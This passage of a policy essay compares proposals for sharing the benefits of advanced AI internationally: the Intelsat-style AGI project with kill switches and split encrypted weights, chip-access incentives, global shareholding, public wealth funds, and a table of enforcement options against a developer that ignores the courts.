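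Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* concludes that both the United States and its allies did better than if the Americans had acted alone. The record supports this, but the partners had bargaining power that they might lack with AI. An international call needs equipment at both ends, so Comsat could not run a global service without foreign telephone authorities, even after the satellites worked. A company or government with advanced AI might be able to profit from it without anyone else's help.

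Intelsat was also much less secret than most of the earlier projects. Its founders agreed to register the treaty with the UN, and members could see and vote on the budgets and charges.

### An Intelsat for AGI

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the research organisation Forethought adapts this model for AI, in a plan it presents as unfinished. The United States would own 52 percent of the project. Eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would own 15 percent between them, and others could buy 23 percent.

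The last 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that had agreed not to train frontier models. They would also get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, trade in AI products, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose AI-related trade.

Forethought would divide half of the 10 percent equally among these countries and the other half in proportion to population. If every country qualified, India, with nearly 18 percent of the world's people, would get about 0.9 percent of the project. A country needs more than 1 percent of the investment for a seat on the board, and it isn't clear whether free shares would count toward that.

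The United States could win ordinary votes on its own. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If votes matched shares, the founders would have 67 percent, just enough to make major decisions without anyone else.

Forethought also proposes physical safeguards in case the Americans try to take over. The project would put half its data centres outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could unlock the model. This would make a takeover harder, but whoever runs the model has to decrypt the weights and might be able to copy them then.

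Countries outside the project would have no kill switch and hold none of the model weights. Their main leverage would be their ability to build competing models, which would shrink each year they kept their promise not to. A country that stopped training frontier models in 2027 could put little pressure on the project by threatening to start again in 2035.

The promise to these countries would therefore be most believable while the project still had something to fear from them. Forethought wants to share benefits partly so that outsiders have less reason to steal the weights or build unsafe AI of their own. Once the project was far enough ahead, it would have less reason to share. The shares would be safer than the cheap access, which the project could cut off at any time, but a country with a share of under 1 percent would have little power to object.

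The timing of the renegotiation could further weaken the other countries' bargaining position. The founders would settle the permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members were becoming more important to the system when they renegotiated, but after AGI the other countries might have much less to offer.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar American-led project with allies and uses access to advanced chips as an incentive to join. Under a related agreement, countries without certified AI regulation could not import these chips. This would put pressure on countries that need chips but do little to hold the United States to its promises.

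Allies that help make AI chips might be able to hold a developer to its promise to share the benefits. Belfield points out that for many steps in the AI supply chain, only one to three companies can do the work. The Netherlands and Japan, for instance, make machines that chip factories need. An AI developer would probably keep needing new chips after it succeeded, so these countries could have lasting leverage, as Belgium did with uranium. Most of the countries that would be promised a share have no comparable leverage.

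### Public shares and wealth funds

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes letting people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies building AGI. He argues that property rights are better tested than a new international institution would be, and that powerful shareholders would have a reason to defend those rights.

Bostrom compares the results on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. A project that belonged equally to all Americans and to nobody else would score about 0.96. Worldwide share ownership is somewhat more equal, probably scoring between 0.90 and 0.92, but people with no savings would still get nothing unless a government or charity bought shares for them.

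O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies, pay dividends to the public and give people a vote. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, mention an "AI Growth Bond", which would buy shares and distribute the dividends internationally. Both are still only ideas, and no treaty or law supports them.

A fund that already owns shares is hard to cheat, but buying enough of them would be extremely expensive. Companies can also resist the purchase. O'Keefe and colleagues note that boards often stop buyers from acquiring even 10 to 15 percent of a company's shares by using "poison pills", which make a takeover ruinously expensive.

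The American government has moved towards public ownership, though not towards sharing with other countries. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but the order did not provide money for it. In August the government agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in return for grants. Owning those shares does not oblige it to pay the public a dividend, and a later government could sell them.

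A government can cut payments even from an established fund. Alaska's constitution protects the capital of the state's oil fund but not the yearly dividend to residents. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. A fund meant to share AI profits would need legal protection for its payments as well as for the shares it holds.

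### If the developer becomes too powerful to punish

A company that owed money under a windfall clause would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it might bribe or threaten judges, or outmatch everyone else in court. One of their suggestions is to give the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit. This might make the lawsuit fairer, but a company willing to defy the contract could also cut off that access.

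| Design | Who could enforce it | What they could see | If the developer ignored the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | The distributor | The company's accounts | Payments could stop |
| Sharing between countries | Other governments, if there were a treaty | What arrived, but not what the provider held back | Recipients would keep only what they already had |
| Intelsat for AGI | The founding governments | The project's budget and data centres | Founders could use the kill switches, but outsiders could not |
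| Worldwide shareholding | Shareholders and their governments | Company reports | Governments could seize data centres on their territory |
| National wealth fund | That country's courts and legislature | The fund's holdings | The shares could become worthless |

Kill switches and seizures are the only remedies in the table that would work without the developer's cooperation or a functioning court. But a kill switch can stop the AI without making its owner share the benefits, and a government that used one would lose its own share. The government would also have to act before anyone moved a copy of the model to computers it could not reach.
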